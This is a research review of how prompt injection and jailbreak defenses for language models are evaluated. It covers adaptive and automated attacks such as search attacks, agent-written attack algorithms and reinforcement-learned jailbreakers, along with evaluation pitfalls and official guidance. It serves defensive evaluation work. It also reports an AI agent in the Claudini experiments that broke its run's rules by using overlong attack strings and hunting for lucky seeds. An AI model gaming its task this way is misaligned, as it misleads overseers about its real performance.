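Two adaptive attacks can succeed at very different rates against the same defense. *SecOPD* (2026) describes a different training method and reports that a reinforcement learning attacker succeeded against it 9.0% of the time, compared with 94.0% against Meta SecAlign. When Chen and colleagues ran the 2025 search attack on a model trained this way, it succeeded on 86.7% of SEP tasks. They turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning for that test, which may have been unfair to a method meant for reasoning models. But the reinforcement learning attacker still succeeded 9.0% of the time when they ran it with reasoning off, so most of the gap seems to come from the search attack and its larger number of attempts.

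Results for the older defenses vary too. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that on a small Qwen model, the best fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign were among the strongest defenses against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. Even that rate is well below most of the 2025 figures, though the models and attacks differ too much to say why.

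Researchers often can't rerun the attacks to settle such differences. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, write that most teams keep their code or attacker models private for fear of misuse. They compared attacks on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, as in the 2025 study, using Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's usual defenses. The one open attack they considered reproducible succeeded in two scenarios, and their new attack succeeded in six within 25 queries. A month earlier, Chen and colleagues had released a cheaper version of the 2025 search attack that costs less than $200 to run on all 80 scenarios.

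Kurakin and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.6 Flash without the surrounding defenses on 100 new scenarios, in which the attacker wants a harmless but irrelevant tool call. With a stronger attacking model and up to 320 queries, their attack succeeded on 99. The earlier result of six cases out of 80 may therefore overstate the progress since 2025, when the search attack typically beat an undefended Gemini-2.5 Pro in 13 queries. The change of goal may explain part of the difference between the two Gemini 3.6 Flash results, because a model that recognizes harmful actions can refuse them even after an injection has misled it.

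They also suggest that human red-teaming may be close to its limit, because fewer than 1% of the attacks from a large public contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. However, this figure comes from a static test that replayed recorded attacks on newer models, so it doesn't show how well the same people would do attacking those models directly.

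## Evaluation guidance written for language model defenses

For language models, no single document has replaced the 2019 checklist, but researchers and government institutes have written several narrower guides since early 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote the one closest to a complete procedure, which is meant for companies releasing products rather than researchers proposing defenses.

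### Identifying the model and checking the judge

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) checked 72 papers on language models and security for nine common errors, which they call pitfalls. The papers came from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers read each paper independently and then resolved their disagreements, except for 25 of the 648 ratings, which went to a larger group. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found in them.

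Five of the pitfalls concern data: training on unchecked internet text, trusting labels that a language model produced, letting test data leak into training, training on machine-written text, and learning from irrelevant clues. The other four are cutting off long inputs, using the same prompt for every model, extending claims to untested models, and failing to identify the exact model used.

The last of these affected 62 of the 72 papers wholly or in part, so it accounts for much of the headline result. Only 38 study the security or safety of language models, and the rest use the models for tasks such as finding software bugs. None of the nine pitfalls concerns threat models or adaptive attacks, so a paper could avoid all nine and still evaluate its defense poorly.

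But the missing details can greatly change a result. Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key, told them to protect it, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on another. They also tested copies of the open model CodeLlama that store each weight in only four bits to save memory. The attacks succeeded 15.5% of the time on one supplier's copy and 58.2% on another's. If a paper tested a defense on one of these copies and used the other as the undefended baseline, the difference between the copies could look like the effect of the defense.

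A judge's accuracy can also depend on the model version. When the researchers rebuilt a published hate speech detector with different versions of GPT-4, it caught 82% of hateful posts with one version and 41% with another. A jailbreak judge does similar work, so if a paper identifies its judge only as "GPT-4", readers can't estimate how many harmful replies the judge missed.

Evertz and colleagues recommend reporting the model's exact version, the date of access and all settings. They also recommend having humans check a sample of the judge's labels that is large enough for statistical analysis, and reporting how often the checkers agreed.

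Leaked test data is harder to rule out. In an experiment on finding bugs, adding a fifth of the test set to the training data raised F1, a score that penalizes both missed bugs and false alarms, by 0.08 to 0.11. Evertz and colleagues recommend testing on data from after the model's training ended. A defended model may likewise have trained on the public jailbreaks used to test it. This risk applies to static evaluations, since an adaptive attacker writes new text.

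### Choosing a goal that can be measured

Better reporting doesn't help much if researchers disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that the field has combined the problem of deciding what a model should refuse with the problem of making it keep refusing under attack. For example, some benchmarks count copying copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to refuse it, so those models fail the test without any attack.

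One proposal is to test one kind of harm at a time, starting with kinds that are easy to recognize. For example, a simple program can check whether an attack made a model use slurs, so the evaluator needs no judge and researchers don't have to read as much disturbing material.

They also propose a way to test the attack. Developers would fine-tune a model to withhold some information unless the input contains a hidden trigger, so that evaluators know a successful input exists. This resembles the planted adversarial examples that Zimmermann and colleagues used for image classifiers. It would help replace the 2019 check that an attack without a perturbation budget must always succeed. Schwinn and colleagues note that automated text attacks often fail that check even on undefended models, so failing it no longer suggests that a particular evaluation is faulty. The trigger would have to be discoverable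 by a good search, since no attack will find a long random password.

Another suggestion is to score attacks by how probable they make an affirmative reply, without judging the reply itself. This is a reasonable way to compare search methods on one model, but when a defense filters finished replies, the score has the same flaw as GCG's usual loss.

The "Print exactly Hacked!" tests of StruQ and SecAlign showed that testing with a simple goal can reveal that a defense fails, but provides weaker evidence that it works.

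Schwinn and colleagues discuss this objection themselves. Simplified tests leave out the filters and account monitoring that usually protect a deployed model. People also discovered that most leading models would comply with a harmful request if it was rewritten in the past tense, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. Schwinn and colleagues therefore present narrow tests as an addition to realistic ones.

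Separating goals helps in realistic tests too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested an agent on five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025, updated December 2025) gives an average attack success rate of 57%. Attackers often got the agent to run a malicious program but seldom got it to steal the files. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately because a rare success may do more damage than a common one.

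### Testing what the defense assumes

A defense usually works only if attacks have some particular property. *Breaking the Assumptions*, the August 2026 audit of six jailbreak defenses, based its procedure on this. For each defense, the auditors wrote down the property it depends on and asked whether a fluent jailbreak, such as a role-play scenario, has that property. They predicted what the results would look like if it didn't before examining the data.

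Erase-and-Check, for example, depends on the attack being a block of text at the end of the prompt. The auditors predicted that deleting more text would not help against role-play. The average attack success rate was 13.16% whether they deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, and 13.33% with no defense. Perplexity filtering depends on attacks containing unusual text, and the detector flagged nothing in 3,000 checks.

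The auditors also tested a monitor that checks whole conversations for harmful requests split over several turns, which relies on harmful turns looking more suspicious than ordinary ones. It caught 12.1% of 2,526 successful jailbreaks and raised an alarm in 15.1% of the conversations where no jailbreak succeeded. Its designers had reported 93% success on another benchmark, but they had not specified how to add up suspicion over several turns. The auditors chose their own rule, so the poor result applies to their version of the monitor.

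The auditors condensed the work into four steps for anyone about to deploy a defense:

1. Write down the assumption, reconstructing it if the designers never stated it.
2. Check the arithmetic behind any guarantee.
3. Measure whether the defense makes attacks more successful as well as less.
4. Try at least one kind of multi-turn attack.

The second step can rule out a guarantee before any experiment. Suppose a defense makes N altered copies of a prompt and all N come out safe. The lower confidence limit on the true share of safe copies is

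$$(\alpha/2)^{1/N}$$

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. A guarantee for the majority vote needs this limit to be above one half. With five copies it is 0.48 and with six it is 0.54, so a defense that votes over five copies can't give the guarantee even when they all agree.

The evidence behind the third step is weaker. Attacks succeeded more often with a defense than without it in 11 of 30 combinations of model and defense. The largest rise was from 24% to 38%, when the auditors added SmoothLLM to Microsoft's Phi-4. But six of the 11 rises were five percentage points or less. Two of those six occurred with the perplexity filter, which can block a prompt but can't make the model more likely to comply, so those two rises probably reflect variation between runs. Even the Phi-4 result has a p-value of about 0.03, and in 30 comparisons one or two would reach 0.05 by chance. Measuring in both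 directions is still sensible, since it takes no extra work.

The audit leaves out the main requirement of the 2019 guidance, which is to test a defense with attacks adapted to it. Its 100 single-turn prompts came mostly from public sources, and the attacker didn't know which defense was in place. The auditors reason that no one can claim a defense resists better prompts if it fails against public ones. Their procedure is therefore good for rejecting defenses, but passing it is only weak evidence of robustness.

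### Who attacks, and how many times

Outside researchers had broken more than 50 published defenses in earlier work, mostly on images. In early 2025, Schwinn and colleagues thought this was unlikely to happen again with language models. Because the models are expensive to run and attacks on them are inefficient, they expected many researchers to lack the money or the incentive to test defenses.

Within a year, Nasr and colleagues had re-tested twelve defenses, Zhan and colleagues eight, and Jia and colleagues five. The prediction was therefore too pessimistic, although the largest of these teams included staff from leading AI companies. The resources needed also depend heavily on the attack. Choudhary and colleagues broke DataSentinel using only manually written text.

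Schwinn and colleagues want academics to make re-testing easier by concentrating on open models, including small ones, and by sharing attack code and public rankings. They ask companies to keep fixed versions of closed models available to researchers for a guaranteed period. They also want designers to test a new defense against a broad set of well-documented attacks, not just the latest one. This would make papers easier to compare, but designers could tune their defenses to a standard set. Schwinn and colleagues still consider adaptive attacks crucial.

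CAISI measured how much adapting an attack can raise its success rate. It tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and AISI then had people develop new attacks using some of the user tasks in the office workspace, and tried them on the remaining tasks, where the best succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so their success was not limited to tasks like those used to develop them. The experiment covers one model, now two years old, with no separate defense added.

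CAISI also repeated each of its five malicious tasks 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. As in the repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, some tasks must have been much harder than others, which is another reason to report each task's success rate separately.

A later contest, hosted by the security firm Gray Swan, tested many more models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. With so many attempts, this result is little help in comparing the models, but the number of successes differed sharply between them.

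Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. An evaluator who can't attack a system directly should therefore develop attacks on the most resistant model available. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues similarly recommended adversarially trained classifiers as a source of transfer attacks.

### Official guidance and its authority

AISI published its principles in February 2025. They cover misuse safeguards, meaning anything a company does to stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. These safeguards include controlling who can use the system, which the 2019 guidance did not consider.

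AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes five steps for a company to follow. First, the company states what its safeguards must prevent, which attackers it is considering and what it assumes about them. Second, it lists the safeguards it plans to use. Third, it collects evidence that they work, for example from human red-teaming, automated attacks or static evaluations, and has outsiders gather or review some of it. Fourth, it plans regular re-testing, because new jailbreaks will appear after release. Fifth, it argues in writing that the evidence and the plan are sufficient, ideally in a form that outsiders can criticize.

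AISI based its guidance on its experience testing companies' safeguards and on discussions with developers. It also published a template of questions for companies to answer. It encourages but doesn't require developers to use both documents. As of late October 2026, AISI's list of posts included no revised edition.

*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, a May 2025 follow-up by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, covers how to use the results. It describes existing tests as a patchwork that is hard to connect to real decisions. In its example, a hypothetical company measures how much effort attackers need to get past its safeguards, then uses that figure to estimate how much the product raises the risk of harm. Evaluators following the 2019 approach instead assume an attacker with unlimited patience and check whether any attack exists. A company deciding whether to release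 a product may need to know how much effort an attack takes, but it will overestimate that effort if its testers miss an easy attack.

In July 2026, an international network of ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU, completed its first guidance for independent evaluators. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and keeping logs. It concerns AI evaluation in general rather than defenses. In a companion article, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive details, including some about jailbreaks. The 2019 guidance advised releasing code without making such an exception.

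US guidance on agents was still at an early stage in 2026. In January, a NIST notice in the Federal Register (2026) described the risks of agent hijacking and some defenses that companies had begun to use. The public had 60 days to send examples and recommendations. The security standards that CAISI develops with industry are voluntary, as CIO Dive reported, and none of this official advice binds anyone who publishes or sells a defense.

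### The 2019 items compared with newer advice

The table compares the 25 items from 2019 with the newer texts, including AISI's published summary of its principles. "Kept" means at least one newer text recommends or applies the same idea. "Changed" means a newer text serves the same purpose in a different way, and "dropped" means none recommends the item. The last eight rows list new items.

| Item | Mark | In the newer texts |
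|---|---|---|
| Think instead of following the list mindlessly | Kept | Evertz and colleagues say their advice is not a fixed checklist |
| State a precise threat model | Kept | AISI asks for requirements, attackers and assumptions |
| Run adaptive attacks | Kept | CAISI builds attacks for the model; *Breaking the Assumptions* does not |
| Release code and models | Changed | Use open models, or identify closed ones exactly |
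| Report accuracy without an attack | Kept | Jia and colleagues score ordinary tasks |
| Run sanity tests on success rates | Changed | Schwinn and colleagues think the old tests need rethinking for text |
| Plot success against perturbation budget | Changed | CAISI compares one attempt with 25 |
| Check that adaptive attacks do best | Dropped | CAISI's attacks pass, but it doesn't list the check |
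| Describe attacks and settings | Kept | Evertz and colleagues add prompt format and number precision |
| Use attacks that really differ | Kept | Schwinn and colleagues want a broad set |
| Try attacks without gradients | Changed | People and language models now do most of the attacking |
| Try attacks made on a similar model | Changed | In Gray Swan's contest, attacks made on more robust models carried over best |
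| Average over a defense's random choices | Changed | CAISI repeats attacks because replies vary |
| Work around unusable gradients | Dropped | Schwinn and colleagues mention it only as past practice |
| Check that the attack has converged | Dropped | No equivalent |
| Explore the attack's settings | Changed | Evertz and colleagues treat the prompt as a setting to vary |
| Compare with prior work | Kept | Schwinn and colleagues propose public rankings |
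| Test broader threat models | Changed | CAISI adds new settings and kinds of harm |
| Investigate proofs | Changed | *Breaking the Assumptions* checks whether a proof's conditions hold |
| Attack with random noise | Dropped | No equivalent |
| Aim for particular wrong answers and for any | Changed | CAISI reports each malicious task separately |
| Remove parts of the defense | Kept | AISI accepts tests of single safeguards |
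| Try new attacks on weak models | Kept | Schwinn and colleagues propose a model with a hidden trigger |
| Try data other than images | Changed | Evertz and colleagues warn against claims about untested models |
| Count an input as broken if any attack breaks it | Dropped | CAISI combines repeated attempts, not different attacks |
| Validate the judge | New | Evertz and colleagues want people to check a sample |
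| Try multi-turn attacks | New | *Breaking the Assumptions* |
| Use human red-teaming | New | AISI, CAISI, and Nasr and colleagues |
| Measure general utility | New | Jia and colleagues test many tasks, where a classifier has one |
| Check for leaked test data | New | Evertz and colleagues |
| Write down the defense's assumption and predict how it fails | New | *Breaking the Assumptions* |
| Report where the defense helps attackers | New | *Breaking the Assumptions* |
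| Re-test after release | New | AISI |

### Whether a common checklist would help

All five dropped items help an evaluator notice that the attacks were too weak. Some of them, such as working around gradients, matter less when people write the attack text by hand. Checking that adaptive attacks do better than attacks not designed for the defense still matters a great deal, because Jain and colleagues, the StruQ paper, and Narisetty and colleagues all reported adaptive attacks that did worse.

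A shared list would be most useful for things that people forget. Of the 62 papers that failed to identify a model exactly, none mentioned the omission, and many could have fixed it by adding one line. By contrast, nine of the 15 papers that relied on unchecked labels from a language model discussed the risk. Researchers who already know about a problem need a practical way to deal with it more than a reminder.

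The objections from 2019 still apply. A checklist records past mistakes, and nobody writing one for image classifiers in 2019 had reason to include validating a judge. Different defenses also need different tests. The test that Narisetty and colleagues propose for fixed rules, in which the attacker uses only permitted tool calls, would be meaningless for a jailbreak filter. And yes-or-no items encourage thin answers like those of Jiang and colleagues.

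Requiring numbers in the checklist would avoid part of this problem. Designers could report the success rates of their best adaptive attack and the best fixed attack, with the same number of attempts for each. They could also report the success rate without the defense, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people confirmed, and how many ordinary tasks were completed at the same settings. Readers could then spot a weak attack without trusting the designers' opinion of it.

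Independent re-testing would still be necessary, because those figures would not reveal a better attack that nobody had tried. Someone would also need to enforce a new list. AISI and CAISI can only encourage its use, but conference reviewers can reject papers that omit the figures. Schwinn and colleagues already ask reviewers to value reproducible, comparable results over record-breaking ones.

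## Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues ended their 2020 study by predicting that "no automated tool will be able to comprehensively evaluate the robustness of a defense", however sophisticated the tool. Language models now write attack texts, and even attack algorithms, so the prediction needs re-examining.

The claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated could mean that no fixed attack works against every defense, which the informal no-free-lunch argument supports. It could also mean that no system can examine a defense and devise an attack for it. The argument supports this second claim much less, because such a system chooses its attack after seeing the defense. The system is itself a fixed procedure, so a clever designer could build a defense that fools it, but a clever designer could also hide a flaw where human experts wouldn't think to look. The argument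 therefore gives no reason to expect people to stay ahead of programs, and only experiments can settle whether they will.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes an early experiment with a tool that builds an attack for each defense from parts that had worked in earlier adaptive attacks. On ten of 24 defenses, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, the standard automated suite, and on the other 14 it did about as well or better. The tool could only recombine known techniques, and its designers considered truly new attacks out of reach for full automation.

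### Agents that attack published defenses

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language model agents could carry out the whole attack. Two of the team, Carlini and Tramèr, had also made the 2020 prediction. An agent receives a defense's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that fool the defense. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy falls below half its accuracy on the clean images.

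The team narrowed about 600,000 papers down to 211 with varied defenses and public code. They got defenses from only 46 of these papers to run, which gave them 51 real implementations. The rest failed mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. The team also added 24 defenses from a Google self-study course, whose designers had rewritten them to be easy to analyze.

| Model | Course exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
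|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |

The 13% stands for six of the 51 defenses, although a chart caption in the paper gives nine.

The agent worked in four steps: get the defense running in a standard form, make it differentiable, take one gradient step, and then take many. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31 of the real defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Half of its 40 failures came at the first step, before it had begun an attack. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have.

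Much of the gap between the agent's performance on exercises and on real defenses thus reflects difficulty with messy old code. The failures at the last step are more relevant to the 2020 prediction. The agent never worked out how to fix gradients that a defense had masked, which is where an attack most needs to be tailored to the defense. Even giving the agent the paper describing a successful attack on the defense made no significant difference.

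Coding agents have improved greatly since these models were released, so the percentages are a poor guide to what agents could do in late 2026.

### Agents that write attack algorithms

In *Claudini*, from March 2026, researchers gave a coding agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, a library of more than 30 published white-box attacks on text, along with their scores. The agent proposed a new algorithm, wrote the code, tested it under a fixed computing budget, read the results and tried again, about a hundred times per run.

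One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that decides whether a message breaks a safety policy. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others. The best existing method got 47.5% of these past the safeguard, while the best algorithms from two separate runs got 75% and 80% past.

In another experiment, the agent developed algorithms for a pure search problem, making three ordinary models output random strings of tokens, without seeing any defense. The researchers then tested these algorithms on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, where the goal was again to make the model print "Hacked". The best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best existing method after careful tuning.

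The second result is impressive, but it is odd evidence for automated *adaptive* attacks, because an algorithm developed without any knowledge of Meta SecAlign can't have been fitted to it. The agent had built a better general-purpose attack. Even in the safeguard experiment, people chose the output that the attack should force, in which the model skips its reasoning and declares the message safe. The agent improved the search for an input that produced this output. In the terms of the 2020 study, the agent found better ways to optimize a loss function that people had already picked.

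The algorithms were also not very original. Most combined parts of published attacks and adjusted their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stuck search moving again. When the agent started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on one task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library.

Agents can also change the strategy itself. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) had a coding agent edit a program that generates jailbreaks, and varied how much the agent could change. Late in the runs against GPT-4.1, the average success rate was 46% when the agent could only adjust numbers, 64% when it could also add prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the program freely. The study tested models rather than named defenses, so it doesn't show whether an agent could find the weak point of a particular defense.

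### Automated research as a minimum bar

*Claudini* proposes that no new defense's robustness claims be considered credible unless the defense survives this kind of automated research. This is a sound way to reject defenses, because a working attack refutes a robustness claim no matter who or what devised it. A designer who has the weights also has little excuse for skipping a test that runs unattended.

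The proposed minimum standard has gaps. Its attacks need gradients and a fixed target output, so they don't directly suit closed products or rules enforced outside the model. Gradient attacks on text are also often weaker than attacks written by a language model, so a defense could meet the standard and still fail against fluent text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG, a gradient attack, with TAP, in which a language model writes and revises the attack. On a small open model doing AgentDojo tasks, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%.

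The result also depends on the agent. On the random-string task, algorithms written by the open model GLM-5.1 did worse than the best existing method after ordinary tuning. A designer could choose a weak agent, run it in good faith and report that the defense survived. The standard would have to specify the agent, the computing budget and the starting library.

Someone would also have to watch the agent. Late in one safeguard run, it began using longer attack strings than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. Testing exposed the problem, because the agent's score on the training request improved greatly but its success on requests it had never seen didn't.

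### Attackers that learn from replies

Other systems keep the attack algorithm fixed and let the attacker learn from the target's behavior. In *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write jailbreaks. In each cycle, the model writes prompts, the target answers them, and a judge scores the answers. Training then makes the model more likely to write prompts like the high-scoring ones. They call this Indirect Harm Optimization and hope it can become a standard test, as AutoAttack did for image classifiers.

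The revised paper, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), replaces "adaptive" in its earlier title with "adapting". It reserves "adaptive" for attacks that people design for one defense and uses "adapting" for attacks that adjust themselves using feedback. The distinction is useful because an adapting attack can fit a defense without using any knowledge of how that defense works.

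The attacker had up to 512 tries at each of 40 new requests. Against Circuit Breakers, it succeeded on 72% of them, compared with 25% for the best other attack. Adding an external detector reduced these rates to 57% and 20%. An automated judge scored the answers, and one of the researchers labelled a sample of those it flagged by hand. The corrected rates were lower, particularly for Circuit Breakers, but the new attack still clearly outperformed the untrained attacker it started from.

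Limbach and colleagues also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model whose provider adds an undisclosed filter. An attacker trained on that system succeeded on 85.0% of requests, and one trained on an unrelated open model, with no practice against the target, succeeded on 92.5%. They suspect that the easier open model gave the attacker more successes to learn from. If so, a strong defense could deprive such an attacker of feedback, much as masked gradients stop PGD, and still have weaknesses. They had first considered testing OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account despite having granted them research access.

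Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, came closer to automating the reasoning. Their attacker isn't told which defense is running. In each round, it is given the success rate of earlier injections, writes down what kind of defense is probably active, and then writes a new injection. Against agents running on GPT-4o-mini, six rounds raised the success rate against the PIGuard filter to 28.0%, from 0% with a fixed attack. Three of the systems that restrict an agent's actions, Progent, CaMeL and ROPE, largely withstood the attacks, though Ma also led the development of ROPE. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) also has attackers refine their attacks separately for each defense, for up to ten rounds.

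Extra tries can raise an attacker's success rate even if it learns nothing from earlier ones. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, an ICML 2026 benchmark of 21 scenarios by Jain and colleagues, attacks with up to 15 rounds succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, up from 0–1% in the first round. (The conference abstract had given slightly higher figures.) To test whether learning contributed, Jain and colleagues compared two attackers on three scenarios, giving each 15 tries. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and the one that could not see them succeeded in none.

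They also replayed successful attacks. These worked again on the same model 67.2% of the time but on a different model only 11.8% of the time, so the attackers had fitted their texts to the target. Different attackers also found different weaknesses. Pooling three of them produced about twice as many distinct successes as the best one alone, for three times the effort. The success rate was still rising after 15 rounds. Jain and colleagues note that attacker models sometimes refuse to write an attack, and Hofer and colleagues saw the same, so a success rate of zero can reflect the attacker's safety training rather than the strength of the defense.

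### The output filter that never leaked

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, ran a much longer contest. They put three secrets in a model's instructions, and a second model tried to extract them. It sent ten attacks per round and rewrote the most successful ones. Most of the team work at Swept AI, which sells security testing.

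Short tests made some defenses look much stronger than they were. Placing security rules at both ends of the prompt allowed only one fragment of the instructions to leak in 25 rounds, but failed almost completely in round 277. The other defenses that tried to block attacks before the model answered, each tested alone, failed between rounds 39 and 247. An output filter, which uses ordinary code to block any reply containing text from the instructions, allowed no leaks in 500 rounds, both alone and combined with the other defenses. Deep and colleagues repeated both tests three times and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, though six runs of 5,000 attacks make 30,000.

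Were those attacks fitted to the filter? The scoring rules suggest that they couldn't have been. The scorer counted a leak only if the reply contained a secret, the assistant's name or at least seven consecutive words of the instructions. The filter blocked replies that contained text from the instructions. Let y be a reply and P the set of protected strings. If the filter and the scorer both look for the strings in P, then

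$$y\text{ reaches the user}\;\Rightarrow\; y\text{ contains nothing in }P\;\Rightarrow\;\text{score}(y)=0$$

Barring a programming error, no attack could have scored above zero, however long the test ran. If a model had revealed a secret in encoded form, the filter would have let it through and the scorer would have recorded a success for the defense. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both checks would miss encoded or reworded leaks. The attacker could still study how the defender responded, but because every attempt scored zero, it couldn't use the scores to choose which attacks to build on.

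More worryingly, their own account of the other defenses describes some attacks that extracted information without the model ever printing a secret, by observing how its refusals changed with the question. A filter that searches for the secret's exact text would miss these leaks. A fairer test would ask the attacker to state the secret at the end and count a correct answer as a leak, however the attacker got it.

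The comparison with other defenses is also less clear than it looks. When the researchers combined everything except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was 0.10, and a single secret would have scored 0.30. By this scorer, the combined defenses kept all three secrets for 500 rounds without the filter. The filter's result of zero shows only that it blocks exact copies, though checking outputs in ordinary code is still sensible because a prompt cannot change the code's rule.

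### How much of the 2020 prediction survives

The 2020 prediction still holds for any fixed attack, but it is already partly wrong for systems that fit their attacks to a target, because programs now do much of the searching that Tramèr and colleagues did by hand, and sometimes do it better than existing methods.

Deciding what to search for is less automated, and an agent given a bad objective will optimize it efficiently. People chose the target output in *Claudini*, the judge in Indirect Harm Optimization, and the scorer that made the output filter look perfect. In 2020, *The Odds are Odd* and Asymmetrical Adversarial Training looked robust because their designers had optimized the wrong objective.

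Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, have also automated some of this reasoning. Before their system designs an attack, it must write down why the attack should work and what result would disprove that explanation. It keeps the explanations that pass repeated tests. Attacks based on them succeeded 47.0% of the time with one attempt at each new case, compared with 32.8% for the best competing method. The targets were coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex rather than published defenses, but the procedure closely resembles how the 2020 team worked and doesn't seem to require a person.

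### What a failed automated attack proves

A successful attack settles the matter if it stays within the threat model and someone has checked that the success is real. The value of a failure depends on how often the attack would have broken a bad defense. Let q be the share of defenses that are sound and b the chance that the attack breaks an unsound one. If the attack never breaks a sound defense, then

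$$\Pr[\text{sound}\mid\text{attack fails}]=\frac{q}{q+(1-q)(1-b)}$$

Suppose one defense in five is sound. If an attack that breaks 90% of unsound defenses fails against a particular defense, the probability that the defense is sound rises from 20% to 71%. If the attack breaks only 30% of unsound defenses, its failure raises that probability to only 26%.

Evaluators can estimate b by running the attack on defenses that others have already broken. For example, AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard was 28.0%, well below the 71% that the 2025 search attack reached on a different model with a much larger budget. AutoDojo's failure against a new filter would therefore be weak evidence that the filter is robust.

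The same applies to attacks that people write. In *AgentDyn* (2026), handmade adaptive attacks succeeded only 2.1% of the time on GPT-5 mini, 5.6% on GPT-5.1 and 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, hardly more often than a standard fixed attack. *AgentDyn* attributes this partly to attack research lagging behind defenses.

Designers also have to decide what to do with an automated attack that fails. *APEX* (2026), an October paper on a defense for agents, reports that AutoDojo improved little on the original attacks in one setting. The paper omits that setting from its reported stress tests because the attack put too little pressure on the defense, and says that stronger attacks are needed. The designers deserve credit for disclosing this. But the attack may have been a poor fit for that agent, or APEX may have stopped it, and readers would need the attack's success rates with and without APEX to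 tell which.
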